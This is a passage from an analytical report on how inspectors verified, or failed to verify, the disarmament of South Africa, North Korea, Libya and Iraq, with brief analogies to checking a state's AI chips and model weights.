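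The total in the table is about 70 kilograms higher than the roughly 921 kilograms South Africa declared in 1991. Staff recovered, identified or measured the additional material after the plant had closed, in places such as scrap, filters and cold traps. Nobody has suggested that South Africa was hiding it, but the original declaration, taken literally, omitted more than a bomb core's weight of HEU, though at low enrichment.

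Imports were the weakest part of the count. South Africa had bought natural uranium abroad as feed until 1979, and low-enriched uranium in 1981, but it would not show inspectors the shipping documents because doing so would identify the suppliers. The missing documents mattered because a plant can produce HEU faster if it starts with low-enriched uranium. The inspectors analyzed samples and found no evidence that South Africa had fed the imported low-enriched uranium into the plant, but they had to rely largely on South Africa's own records for the quantities.

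Göttsche concludes that in 1993 the IAEA could not strictly rule out additional highly enriched uranium (HEU). Inspectors said the HEU was fully accounted for only later, after they had measured the various kinds of waste. Newer methods would help only somewhat. Sharp shows that traces of uranium-234 in the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, indicate how highly a plant enriched its product. If the program was small and the composition of its feed was known, careful measurements could at best establish the amount of weapon-grade product to within about 13 percent. For a stock the size of South Africa's, that margin is still close to 100 kilograms, enough for nearly two bombs. The nearest equivalent for a frontier training program would be a count of AI chips, which are discrete objects.

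### Checking bombs that no longer existed

The inspectors who examined the weapons program in April 1993 found the weapons dismantled and much of the paperwork gone. Armscor had cut up, melted or detonated the sensitive parts, but it had kept some of the bombs' other components, along with "build-history" logbooks and brief handwritten lists of what its staff had taken apart. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could make out the Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault comparing the components with these records, and the identification numbers matched.

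The records had gaps. Armscor had no dismantling records for the experimental models or for the first device, which it had kept for a demonstration test. No one had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used, because the staff thought of it as ordinary metal.

Matching serial numbers showed what had become of the bombs that South Africa admitted to, but it could not rule out an eighth bomb, since a state that kept one would have removed its logbook. The uranium count limited how many undeclared bombs there could have been. An eighth core would have needed about 55 kilograms of HEU, and the plant would have had to make that much more than its operating history suggested. Iraq, which destroyed weapons without documenting it, had no comparable serial-number evidence.

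The IAEA learned much of the rest from interviews. Its staff are not supposed to learn how to design a nuclear weapon, so only someone who already knew could ask the detailed questions. The agency had one such employee, Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer. Kelley writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that he conducted the interviews that touched on design, with a Russian contractor assisting on one visit, and gave the director general a statement of his findings that left the designs out. The other member states had to rely on his judgment on these points.

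The inspectors also needed a definition of destruction, because any machine part can be rebuilt. They counted a component as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognize its function, or if restoring it would take longer or cost more than designing and building a new one. They applied a similar test to the shafts at Vastrap, which Armscor filled with sand and concrete in July 1993 while inspectors watched. This standard is practical for anyone closing a program because it is based on how much the old equipment would help in a restart.

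At the end, the team recommended that South Africa keep its remaining weapon records for three months in case of further questions and then destroy them too. Perricos remembers trucks full of paper going out to the desert for burning. The IAEA kept its own notes locked up in Vienna, gave no copies to member states, and then lost most of them. According to Kelley, some of the files turned up in 2008, and a clerk destroyed them the following year. Nobody can now re-examine most of the evidence for the part of the verdict that concerns the weapons.

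### Access and its two limits

Kelley estimates that inspectors did about 30 person-days of fieldwork on the weapons and hundreds on the uranium. The visiting teams had about a dozen members, who drove rental cars and chose their own hotels. Many had come straight from inspecting Iraq and expected lies and obstruction. The South Africans had watched inspectors demolish buildings in Iraq and feared the same treatment. Kelley says both sides relaxed within a day or two.

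South Africa let the inspectors talk to the people involved and see nearly everything they asked for, including sites with no declared link to the program. The two sides agreed on two exceptions in advance. The inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers, because South Africa had been under sanctions and the answers might have led to prosecutions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs, because the answers could have exposed conventional military secrets soon after a war. American officials dealt with the missiles separately and destroyed much of South Africa's capacity to build them.

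Kelley thinks that the exceptions were reasonable and did not prevent a resolution. That seems right on whether South Africa still had bombs, since neither missiles nor invoices could change how much HEU the plant had made. But the ban on asking about suppliers had a drawback. Kelley reports that in 1993 the Circle was making magnets of the size and strength used in uranium enrichment centrifuges. He thinks this work may have benefited the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to other states. A state can close its own program while its engineers and suppliers continue parts of it for someone else.

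### How long the verdict took

| Date | Finding | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | "No evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete | The balances at two enrichment plants; the weapons program, not yet disclosed |
| September 1993 | "Reasonable to conclude" that the plant's HEU output matched the declaration; "no indication" of usable weapon components | The balance at the second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium; the waste |
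| 1995 | The check of the initial report officially complete, by Kelley's account | Mixed and contaminated waste |
| 2010 | The broader conclusion, for the first time | Some HEU waste, until 2012 |

The 2010 date comes from Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

Confirming the end of South Africa's program, which completed six bombs, took 19 years, but the task was less difficult than that suggests. Kelley says that the fate of the weapons and their uranium was clear within six months. The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for states that have accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The model for these protocols dates from 1997, and South Africa adopted its own in 2002. Much of the remaining work was measuring small amounts of HEU in thousands of waste drums, which Kelley calls an accounting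 problem and not a sign that anyone feared the program would be revived.

South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium (HEU). Albright estimates that at the end of 2014 it still had 700 to 750 kilograms, of which 220 to 250 kilograms was unused material enriched to 80 or 90 percent, enough for about four bombs of the old design. The country has used its HEU to run its research reactor and make medical isotopes, under inspection, and the United States has tried to persuade it to give up most of the stock. South Africa proved that it had closed its program, but it never claimed to have given up the means to start another.

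### Why outsiders believed it

Political conditions made it plausible that South Africa had really ended its program, so an observer would start with a lower estimate of the probability of cheating. A ceasefire had ended the war in Angola, sanctions were hurting, and apartheid was about to collapse. The bombs had never had much support. Kelley found little sign that the armed forces had wanted them, and a safety defect had stopped the program from delivering a usable one for about five years in the 1980s. The outgoing government wanted an independent record of what it had done before a very different one took over. But most of this was equally true in 1992, when the same government was still concealing that the program had ever existed. An outgoing government might also hide a weapon from its successor.

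Cooperation is also ambiguous evidence, because South Africa was already giving inspectors access in 1992, before it announced that it had built nuclear weapons. It became better evidence after the announcement, when engineers who had built the bombs answered questions from a specialist who could judge whether their answers made sense. A state that still had something to hide would have taken a considerable risk by allowing those interviews.

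*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a comparative study of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, concludes that technical capability did not limit the inspectors in any of the four countries, and that the key factor was whether the state wanted to show that it was complying. This is a persuasive explanation of why some inspections went quickly and others dragged on, but it leaves out how much depended on the production records. A forger would have had to invent fifteen years of electricity readings, breakdowns and clerks' handwriting, on paper of the right age, and make them agree with one another and with the metal in the vault. If the AEC had followed the five-year rule and thrown the old ledgers away, South Africa would have been just as willing to show that it was complying but would have had far less evidence.

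### The same kind of check in North Korea

In 1992 the IAEA was also checking North Korea's first declaration. North Korea said it had separated plutonium, the other material used in bombs, only once, in 1990, when it extracted a single batch from damaged reactor fuel rods containing 84 grams of it. Göttsche describes how the IAEA checked this claim. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium is the isotope plutonium-240, so each batch has a characteristic share. Separation leaves traces of plutonium in the waste, and if there has been only one batch, the share in the waste should match the share in the product. The plutonium that North Korea presented contained 2.4 percent plutonium-240, but the plutonium in the waste contained about 2.25 percent.

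The IAEA concluded from that small mismatch that North Korea had separated kilograms more plutonium than it had declared, but inspectors could not establish the exact amount or source. In March 1993, the month of de Klerk's speech, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later tested nuclear weapons.

The North Korean result makes the South African one more credible because it shows that comparing a declaration with the remaining physical evidence can reveal that a state left something out. The two cases also show that the size of a discrepancy is a poor indicator of whether a state is hiding something. South Africa's discrepancy was roughly 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but it was within the known measurement error, and it shrank when inspectors reviewed the old records with the AEC. North Korea's was a fraction of a percentage point, but no single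 batch of plutonium could explain it.

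## What did Libya's disarmament prove, and what did it miss?

Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program, and by early March 2004 nearly all the sensitive equipment had left the country. Inspectors had less evidence than in South Africa, because Libya could produce few records and had never made enriched uranium whose amount they could calculate. They relied on the equipment and on information from its foreign suppliers. This was enough to show that Libya no longer had the means to make bomb material, but not that it had kept no copy of its weapon drawings. A parallel effort to eliminate Libya's chemical weapons missed a stock that became known only after the government fell.

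### How the program came to light

The core of the program was the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. Libya began trying to develop its own in the early 1980s and later bought them from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the closing report on the case, describes the purchases. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled machines of an early design, the L-1, and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it received two of a better design, the L-2, and then ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. L-2 parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002.

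Three months later Libya offered British officials to give up its weapons of mass destruction, according to IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, an analysis from an Indian defense institute. The shipments continued during the secret talks that followed. In October 2003 Britain and other states intercepted centrifuge parts bound for Libya on a cargo ship, the BBC China. Libya made its announcement on 19 December. Analysts have cited sanctions, the invasion of Iraq and the program's poor results as reasons. Scholars have argued about the timing ever since, according to an essay from the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

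Kelley, who inspected Libya as well as South Africa, says Western intelligence agencies were well informed about Libya's dealings with Khan. They knew less about where the purchases went. Early in 2003 someone asked him to study satellite images of the Tajura nuclear research center because "something was up," but all the centrifuge and weapon work was at other sites that nobody had yet discovered.

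### What left the country

The IAEA's interim report of May 2004, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, records most of what Libya gave up.

| Item | Quantity | Destination and date |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges and related equipment | 20 complete L-1s and most parts for 200 more; 2 complete L-2s; parts for the L-2 order, but no rotors | United States, late January to early March 2004 |
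| Plant for converting uranium ore concentrate | One, in modules | United States, late January 2004 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich | About 39 kg (uranium content) from 1985; about 2 tonnes from 2000–2001 | United States, from January 2004 |
| Weapon drawings and instructions | One set | United States, end of January 2004 |
| Uranium samples irradiated in a research reactor | Several dozen, of a few grams each | United States, April 2004 |
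| Unused highly enriched reactor fuel | Not given | Russia, under a contract of 25 February 2004 |

One more container of L-2 parts reached Libya in March 2004, because the authorities who seized the BBC China had overlooked it. Libya reported the container and sent it out of the country too.

Handing over equipment is better evidence than a promise because a government that plans to continue loses almost nothing by promising to stop. Suppose every honest state would promise to stop and surrender its equipment, while 90 percent of cheats would make the promise but only 30 percent would also surrender all the equipment that outsiders knew about. The neutral observer from the earlier example, who initially sees a 30 percent chance of cheating, would lower that estimate to 28 percent after the promise and 11 percent after the handover.

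Removal also limits the damage if the state is cheating. A Libya that had lied about its intentions would have had to buy its centrifuges again, from a network that several governments were by then investigating. Removal therefore reduces L, the extra harm from admitting a cheat, in the rule for admitting a state to an agreement. If L falls from nineteen times the harm of refusing an honest state to four times, the coalition can tolerate a 20 percent chance of cheating instead of 5 percent. Seals and cameras give weaker protection, since a government can expel the inspectors and keep the machines.

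The equipment was also useful as evidence after it left Libya. A second IAEA report under the same title, from August 2004, describes how the agency's experts examined the inventory in the United States to check whether Libya's declaration was complete. Inspectors had earlier found the L-2 parts in Libya in unopened boxes, which supported Libya's statement that it had never assembled any.

IAEA rules didn't require any of this. Kelley points out that South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium under ordinary inspection, while the United States took even natural uranium from Libya, because outside governments trusted Libya less.

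Libya did keep 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrate of natural uranium, at Sabha in the south. Workers spent months rearranging the drums so that inspectors could reach them. In July 2004 the inspectors counted 6,367 drums, the number Libya had declared, scanned 160 chosen at random, and weighed and sampled another 23. If 2 percent of the drums had been fakes, scanning 160 would have had a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. If only ten drums had been fakes, the chance would have been 22 percent. Those odds were good enough for yellowcake, because ten drums hold less than half the uranium-235 in one South African bomb, and Libya had no working plant to extract it.

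### Checking the declaration against the suppliers

Libya's first account of more than twenty years of secret work was a four-page timeline. Libya could not always support the timeline with documents, and it blamed repeated reorganizations for the loss of many papers from the 1980s and early 1990s. But nearly all of its technology had come from abroad, so the inspectors could ask the sellers. Khan's network alone had used companies and workshops in thirteen countries.

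Some of the answers supported Libya's account. The yellowcake producers' papers matched the total Libya had declared. Members of the network agreed that Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride but had received only about 2. Inspectors had also detected particles of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment, although Libya said it had never enriched any uranium. Libya explained that the particles had arrived on used equipment. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge parts for comparison, and the analysis supported that explanation.

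Libya's account also had gaps. The timeline dated Libya's dealings with the network from 1995, but in early 2007 members of the network told the IAEA that the dealings had begun earlier. Libya then described a meeting with Khan in January 1984 and a purchase agreed around 1990. Former employees of another middleman revealed that Libya had sought designs for several more nuclear plants, including one that could have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Libya handed over the designs, on microfiche, in December 2006. The most sensitive parts were missing, and the numbering on the two storage boxes suggested there had once been more. Libya said it had received nothing else.

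The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* concludes that these omissions did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability. This is a fair reading because the omissions concerned old contacts and designs, and inspectors found no related equipment or buildings. But Libya corrected its account only after someone else had contradicted it, and without information from the suppliers, the IAEA might have accepted the incomplete account.

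But smugglers keep poor records and have reasons to lie. Bottles of uranium compounds were labeled as other chemicals, and the supplier's address did not help trace their origin. In 2008 the IAEA still could not confirm where the 2 tonnes of hexafluoride had come from, though Kelley writes that North Korea produced it. Intelligence on the suppliers had also missed the most alarming item, the drawings and instructions for building a nuclear weapon. Western agencies learned of them only when Libya volunteered them.

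### Two inspectors and thirty days

Kelley and a French weapons engineer carried out the weapon inspection. They had one day with the drawings before the documents went into American and British custody, because the IAEA had nowhere secure to keep them. They used the drawings to work out which machine tools, explosives and other equipment a builder would need, then searched for it. The search took about 30 person-days in the field and covered about 20 facilities, including universities, missile factories and explosives plants.

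No government briefed the inspectors on the Libyan program. They traveled in government cars with official drivers and chose the sites jointly with the National Board for Scientific Research, which had run the weapons program, so surprise visits were impossible. Libya agreed to every site they asked to see, usually within a day. They found no facility for making weapon parts, but some missile factories had vacuum furnaces that could have melted uranium if modified. The IAEA briefly listed those factories for regular inspection, then dropped them because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley thinks the IAEA lost useful knowledge by doing so.

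Libya was much less open with documents. Kelley never received the political papers he requested, and he believes officials were hiding evidence of corruption. If he is right, the refusal had nothing to do with weapons, but nobody could confirm that without seeing the papers. Libya did release some records to the IAEA, including details of its payments to the network and the orders that set up the Board's institutes.

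Kelley also recalls that cooperation stopped quickly once Britain and the United States were satisfied, sanctions ended and oil sales resumed. The IAEA's closing report, however, credits Libya with prompt access throughout, and the microfiches and the revised history both date from 2006 or later. The two accounts may describe different work, since Kelley was looking for weapon-making and the later questions were mostly about nuclear fuel technology. According to the Stimson Center, Libya was frustrated by late 2004 that the promised rewards were arriving so slowly. The coalition had used the first months of 2004, when it had the most leverage, to get the equipment out.

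### The drawings might have been copied

Volunteering the drawings was strong evidence of good faith, since a government that wanted to keep a route to the bomb could have said nothing. But Libya could have copied them before handing them over. It said that these were the only weapon documents it had ever had, that none had come in electronic form, and that it had never acted on them or even checked whether they were credible. The IAEA called it "practically impossible" to prove or disprove that there were no others. The agency was also surprised that a state spending so heavily on enrichment had not looked into what it would need to build the weapon.

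There were specific reasons to doubt that Libya had handed over every copy. In January 2004 it gave inspectors one L-2 centrifuge drawing, one L-1 schematic and some other papers. It later handed over a hard drive and two compact disks, which held full sets of drawings for both machines. The IAEA then discovered that the network also had weapon design information in electronic form. This does not show that Libya kept a copy, but a signed statement and a sealed box could not rule that out.

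Inspectors could check whether Libya was able to use a copy of a weapon design. They concluded that it couldn't make weapon components, and they found no sign that it had tried. Without its centrifuges, Libya also couldn't make the uranium for a bomb. Removing equipment would give less reassurance about copied model weights, because they run on ordinary AI chips.

The IAEA used different words to show how confident it was in a claim. It called a claim "consistent" when the claim agreed with everything the agency knew, and "not inconsistent" when the agency had too little information to confirm the claim but nothing credible that contradicted it.

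| Libya's claim | Main evidence | Finding in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| It imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake | Producers' papers, drum count, samples | Consistent |
| It described its centrifuge purchases after 1995 correctly | Equipment, shipping and payment information, interviews | Consistent |
| The enriched uranium particles came from abroad | Parts from Pakistan | Consistent |
| It received no more hexafluoride from the network | Interviews | Not inconsistent |
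| It received no more plant designs | Microfiches, interviews | Not inconsistent |
| It did nothing with the weapon drawings | Site visits, interviews | Not inconsistent |

Claims that something had not happened mostly received the weaker verdict. In September 2008, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei said that inspections in Libya had become routine but that the agency was still working toward a conclusion about undeclared material. Kelley reports that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion by 2018.

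### The chemical weapons found in 2011

Libya promised to give up its chemical weapons at the same time. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in March 2004 it declared its stock to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. The OPCW described the declaration as "complete" the day it arrived, in *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (2004). The declaration listed about 23 tonnes of mustard agent (later put at 24.7) and no filled munitions.

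Inspectors visited regularly for the next seven years. The OPCW (2011) reported that they watched Libya destroy more than 3,500 empty bombs and, by February 2011, about 55 percent of its declared mustard agent. Then the destruction plant broke down and civil war began. On 1 November 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi fell, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Other governments have since cited Gaddafi's fall as a warning against disarming.

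The finds came from two undeclared sites. In *Statement by Mr Ahmed Hassan Walid* (2011), Libya's representative said that patrols of military sites had discovered chemical weapons in the Sokna region and suspicious munitions in the Sabha region. Inspectors confirmed both the mustard agent and the munitions in January 2012, according to the OPCW (2012). CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile* reports that the OPCW's spokesman said the shells were not loaded. Libyan specialists later opened two of them, however, and took samples of mustard gas. By January 2014, Libya had destroyed 517 artillery projectiles, eight aerial bombs and 45 bomb components, all of them loaded, according to Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014).

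These weapons held about 1.6 tonnes of mustard agent, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013). That is 6 percent of the revised total of 26.3 tonnes, but it was the part already loaded for use. A coalition that judged the declaration by the share of agent it covered would have scored it at 94 percent, even though it omitted every filled shell.

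The inspectors missed the weapons because they were not searching for them. According to IDSA's analysis, routine OPCW inspections start from the state's own declaration. The treaty also allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but no member had ever used one. Seven years of clean reports from the declared depot therefore provided almost no evidence about other sites. IAEA inspectors were in the Sabha region in 2004, but they were there to count yellowcake. Nobody has established when the munitions arrived there, or whether Gaddafi's officials hid them deliberately or lost track of them, but the declaration was incomplete either way.

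The new government ordered the defense ministry to check every site in the country. By September 2012 the ministry had confirmed no further finds, and Libya's delegation to the OPCW (2012) was asking other states for any information they had. *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* (Horner 2011) reports that US officials suspected Iran of supplying the artillery shells, which Iran denied. Khan's associates had given inspectors an outside list for the centrifuges, but no supplier had done so for the chemical program.

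Leaving material in place caused another problem. Libya's remaining precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, sat in the desert for twelve years after the declaration. When workers moved four of these chemicals into new tanks in 2016, they measured about 496 tonnes, 220 tonnes less than the records showed. Libya's *Annual Report to the Conference of the States Parties* (2017) attributes the loss to evaporation, leaks and spills from corroded tanks. That is plausible, but a state that had diverted some of the chemicals would give the same explanation. Libya then shipped the remaining precursors to Germany for destruction. If it had shipped them out of the country in 2004, as it did with the centrifuges, it would have had far less to explain.

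### Was Libya an easy case?

The nuclear side went well partly because Libya had little to give up. Its first centrifuge effort ended in 1992 without a working machine, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Its engineers got a single L-1 centrifuge running by October 2000 but never finished a cascade, the linked group of centrifuges that enrichment requires. The conversion plant arrived without assembly instructions and could not make uranium hexafluoride. The Stimson Center blames mismanagement and weak institutions, which money and smuggled help could not overcome. A government loses little by surrendering equipment it has never used, so Libya's readiness to do so is a poor guide to how a government with a successful program would behave.

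Libya's dependence on foreign sellers helped the inspectors more than the small size of its program did. The small size did not make everything easier to verify. Libya had no production history to check, and a disk of drawings is easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

The chemical weapons strengthen the argument that Libya was an easy case. IDSA's analysis describes the chemical arsenal as moderately capable while the nuclear effort was making little headway, and the weapons Libya is known to have concealed were chemical. But the chemical inspectors also had weaker methods, so Libya's case alone can't show whether the difference came from its motives or from the inspections. A state with a frontier training program would be giving up something that works, so a coalition should not count on the openness that Libya showed about its centrifuges. However, the coalition could get a better list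 of the state's chips from outside sources if the state had bought them from a few established companies with ordinary sales records.

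## Why could Iraq not prove that its weapons were gone?

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed large stocks of banned weapons without inspectors present, and it kept few records. For the next twelve years it could not show how much it had destroyed. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to disarm Iraq, which no longer had any significant stock of these weapons. The IAEA settled the nuclear part of the case because it could measure uranium and trace foreign purchases, but the chemical and biological weapons left much less evidence.

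### Destruction without witnesses

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Economic sanctions would remain until Iraq complied. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest.

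Kelley recalls that UNSCOM thought it might need only 90 days to finish its work, while Iraq assumed it could soon return to its banned programs. Iraq kept some of its weapons at first, and in June it blocked inspectors at two sites and removed banned equipment. In early July Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industry, gave orders to destroy weapons and related items.

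*Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003), a 173-page working document by the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Iraq said it had disposed of filled bombs and missile warheads, bulk chemical and biological agents, their ingredients, missiles and launchers. It told inspectors that it had wanted to remove things that would "complicate matters and prolong the process." It also said it had destroyed most of the documents.

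*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, describes the thinking behind this and quotes Kamel's instruction to the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration: "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." Officials would deny the rest and destroy it so that the denial would be true. This could work only if nobody found out that the programs had existed. Once inspectors found out, Iraq needed the evidence it had thrown away.

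South Africa, by contrast, had kept the uranium, plant records and numbered parts that let inspectors check its account. A state that shredded its AI chips before inspectors arrived and deleted the serial numbers and purchase records would be in Iraq's position.

### Declarations that kept changing

Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already inspected before the war. Iraq also denied having had a biological weapons program. It presented its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory, and UNSCOM inspectors visited it as such from 1991 to 1995.

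By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence that Iraq had imported huge quantities of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and Iraq had no good explanation for it. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In early August Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed the concealment on him and handed over boxes of documents that had been stored on his chicken farm. Ritter (2000), who had led UNSCOM's unit on concealment, reports in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that Iraq then admitted to having filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents. Iraq also changed its account of the nerve agent VX. It first admitted to making a few grams and eventually to making 3.9 tonnes, according to Boese in *Unfinished Business in Iraq*.

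Iraq also submitted declarations titled "full, final and complete," including one on chemical weapons in 1996 and one on biological weapons in 1997. In December 2002 it submitted another, covering all its programs. Between 1995 and 1997, Iraq repeatedly revised the number of bombs and warheads it said it had filled with aflatoxin, a fungal poison. Some of the farm documents also contradicted the declarations. One set described animal tests of an incapacitating drug that Iraq said it had never tested for toxicity.

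These disclosures made Iraq's declarations more accurate, but they also made Iraq less credible. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* notes that the 1995 revelations strengthened the belief that Iraq had more to hide. That belief was reasonable, because a government that has already replaced one final account may well have to replace the next. UNMOVIC's retrospective acknowledges that the early lies made it "almost impossible" for Iraq to remove the doubt. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, inspectors, especially biological weapons inspectors, stopped verifying declarations and began to work more like detectives.

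UNSCOM's work ended in December 1998, when it reported that Iraq was not complying, its inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for three days. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, with some justification, and refused to let it back. Inspections did not resume until 27 November 2002, under UNMOVIC. Iraq said it had done nothing forbidden in the four years without inspections, so UNMOVIC had to check that claim with no declared stocks or weapons factories to inspect.

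### The balance that would not close

UNMOVIC grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters. Each cluster ended with a list of things Iraq could do to resolve it, partly to protect Iraq from inspectors who might keep raising their demands. These lists did not help much, as the anthrax cluster shows.

Anthrax is a bacterium whose spores can survive for years, so an old stock could still be dangerous. Iraq declared producing 8,445 litres, 20 in 1989 and 8,425 in 1990. An annual report from Al Hakam, which UNSCOM found credible, supports the 1990 figure. Iraq said it had filled 50 bombs and five missile warheads with anthrax, leaving about 3,400 litres in bulk, and had destroyed all of this in July and August 1991.

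Inspectors could confirm that some destruction had taken place. They recovered three intact biological bomb bodies, fragments of 20 others and some destroyed warheads, and they detected live anthrax at the site where Iraq said it had disposed of the bulk agent. But such samples show only that someone disposed of anthrax there, not how many litres or when.

UNMOVIC also suspected that Iraq had made about 7,000 litres more in the first half of January 1991, just before the war. It had unpublished information that Iraq's total stock of biological agent was 7,000 litres larger than declared. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any, and a senior scientist there said the fermenters had been running that month. Iraq had a motive, since it was planning aircraft spray tanks that would have needed more than 24,000 litres. Iraq also said that 167 kilograms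 of yeast extract had been lost or stolen, and making 7,000 litres would have used about 140 kilograms.

| Step in the balance | Anthrax (litres) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared production | 8,445 | Iraq's declaration; plant report for 1990 |
| Left in bulk after filling weapons | about 3,400 | Iraq's declaration |
| Suspected extra production, January 1991 | about 7,000 | Unpublished information, traces at the vaccine plant, missing yeast extract |
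| Bulk anthrax to explain | about 10,400 | The two previous lines added together |
| Bulk destruction confirmed by quantity | none | Live anthrax at the disposal site |

UNMOVIC concluded there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax still existed. It believed that Iraq had moved its bulk anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war, and thought it improbable that anyone would have brought it back in July 1991, when inspectors might arrive at any time. This is a good reason to doubt Iraq's account of where and when it destroyed the anthrax, but a much weaker reason to think Iraq never destroyed it, since Iraq could have poured it away somewhere else.

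The evidence of how much Iraq had produced was no stronger. Unlike South Africa's uranium, bacteria multiply, so inspectors had no fixed quantity to trace. UNSCOM could only estimate what Iraq might have made: 22,000 to 39,000 litres judging by its fermenters, or 15,000 to 25,000 judging by the growth medium Iraq couldn't account for. A fermenter that could have run all year may have stood idle, and inspectors would have needed the plant's logs to tell.

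UNMOVIC asked for those logs, an explanation of the missing growth medium and evidence of the destruction, but Iraq said it had destroyed its production records. In February 2003 Iraq offered to have the disposal site examined with advanced technology, though UNMOVIC doubted that this would resolve the issue. Even a perfect measurement of what Iraq had poured out at Al Hakam would not have accounted for the 7,000 litres that Iraq denied making.

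### Missing did not mean usable

The other gaps varied a great deal in size and importance, as figures from UNMOVIC, Boese and Ritter show.

| Item | Iraq's total | What inspectors could not verify | UNMOVIC's view in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported Scud-B missiles | 819 | 2 missiles | Iraq might have kept some |
| Artillery shells filled with mustard agent | 13,500 on the eve of the war | 550 shells | Still potent |
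| Sarin-type nerve agents | 795 tonnes made | Nearly 4,800 rocket warheads and 12 bombs | Unlikely to be usable |
| Botulinum toxin | About 19,000 litres made | How much Iraq made and destroyed | No longer active |

The missiles came closest to a full count because they were large, separate objects that Iraq had bought from abroad. But even with 817 of 819 accounted for, UNMOVIC would not rule out that Iraq had kept some.

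A new document can reopen the accounting for weapons, as happened with Iraq's chemical bombs. Iraq had declared how many it used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Boese reports that an Iraqi air force document showed about 6,500 fewer, which would mean 6,500 more bombs to find. Iraq replied that the document was incomplete. The inspectors' own tallies did not always agree. Ritter says that UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 12,747 of the 13,500 mustard shells, which would leave 753 missing instead of 550.

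### How the IAEA settled the nuclear file

Iraq lied about its nuclear program too, but the inspectors had better ways of finding the truth. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings before dawn and seized thousands of pages, including two progress reports on the weapon program. Iraq held the inspectors in a parking lot for several days before letting them leave with the documents. Kelley writes that centrifuge inspectors arrived knowing the serial numbers of machines that foreign companies had delivered. The nuclear program's safety department had written fire protection reports covering all its sites, and inspectors used these to map the program. Water samples from Iraq's rivers showed no sign of secret plutonium production.

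By the end of 1992 the inspectors had destroyed most of the nuclear facilities and had accounted for or removed the highly enriched uranium. Kelley estimates that they spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, compared with about 30 on the weapon inspection in Libya.

The inspectors also made mistakes. The IAEA contaminated some of its own samples, which led to false accusations against Iraq. Inspectors also destroyed equipment and buildings before studying them properly, because they feared that the Security Council might end their mission early. When they later asked about one building, the Iraqis answered that the inspectors must have known what it was, since they had blown it up.

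Several drawings of Iraq's bomb design were still missing, and its account of its work on explosive parts was inconsistent. But according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the official investigation into the war, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that by December 1998 the agency had "neutralised Iraq's past nuclear programme" and that no disarmament issues remained. From November 2002, the IAEA therefore investigated only whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear work. The missing drawings mattered less once Iraq had no enriched uranium and no means of making any. The chemical and biological inspectors could not rely on a similar bottleneck, because UNMOVIC believed that Iraq still had the fermenters, growth medium and bacteria to make anthrax.

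The IAEA drew its broader conclusion about Iraq in 2012. Two years later, Iraq reported kilograms of uranium compounds in Mosul that the agency had apparently not known about. Nobody has suggested that the compounds were part of a weapons program, but the IAEA's accounting was not quite complete even where it had the most evidence.

### Copied hard drives and aluminum tubes

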